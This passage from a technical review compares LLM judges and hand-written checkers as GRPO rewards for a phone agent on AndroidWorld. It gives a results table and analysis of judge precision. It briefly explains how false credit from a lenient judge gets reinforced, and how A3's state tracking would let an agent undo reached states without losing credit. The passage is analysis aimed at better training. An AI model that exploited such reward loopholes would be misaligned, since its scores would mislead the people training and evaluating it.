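Wang, Gu and colleagues also used judges to provide training rewards. They trained UI-TARS-7B, a small phone agent, on easy AndroidWorld tasks with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The agent attempts each task eight times, and training reinforces the attempts that scored above the group's average. The researchers compared rewards from AndroidWorld's own checkers with rewards from the simple baseline judge on three backbones. They then tested the trained agents with AndroidWorld's checkers.

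| Reward | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Easy tasks, best | All tasks, best | All tasks, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written checker | 94.6% | 98.6% | 87.2% | 54.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 86.9% | 93.6% | 45.4% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 75.6% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 80.2% | 93.6% | 39.9% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

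("Best" is the highest success rate among the versions of the agent saved during training.)

More accurate rewards produced better agents. GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate as judges, but GPT-5.2 was more precise, and the agent trained on its rewards reached a higher best score. The difference in precision probably matters for training. The published rates imply that Qwen accepted 18 of 127 failed AndroidWorld runs and GPT-5.2 accepted 4. If all eight attempts at a task fail and errors are independent, Qwen has about a 71% chance of accepting at least one, compared with 23% for GPT-5.2. If the judge accepts only one, that failed attempt gets a higher reward than the other seven, so training strongly reinforces it.

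The experiment is too small to confirm this. On all 116 tasks, the best scores of the GPT-5.2 and Qwen agents differ by about 5 successes in 348 attempts, and the two agents tied at the end of training. The reported computing time suggests that each reward had only one training run, so a repeat could change the order. The hand-written checker also had an unfair advantage, because its checks served as both the reward and the final test.

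None of the four rewards was an A3 method or a partial score. Partial rewards could help because GRPO provides no training signal when all eight attempts score zero, as would usually happen on tasks like A3's hard ones. With ESAR as the reward, an attempt that reached four of seven states would get a higher reward than one that reached two.

Partial scores don't remove the danger of false credit. Standard GRPO takes the difference between each attempt's score and the group average, then divides it by the spread of scores within the group. If seven attempts score 3/7 and the judge mistakenly gives the eighth 4/7, the eighth receives exactly the same boost as it would under pass/fail scoring if all eight had failed and the judge had wrongly accepted it. A3 also never removes a state from its set of found states, so an agent would lose no credit by undoing a state it had already reached.

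Some agents already train on rewards for progress. UI-Mem uses the share of completed states, as ESAR does. *Android Coach* (2026) combines a process reward model, which scores individual steps, with a second model that estimates the value of several possible actions on each screen. It improved on UI-TARS-1.5-7B by 7.5% on AndroidLab and 8.3% on AndroidWorld, and trained 1.4 times as efficiently as GRPO at the same success rate. Those gains come from the whole system, so they don't show how much the process reward contributed. A direct test would train the same agent twice on the same tasks, once with a success verdict as the reward and once with the share of essential states completed.
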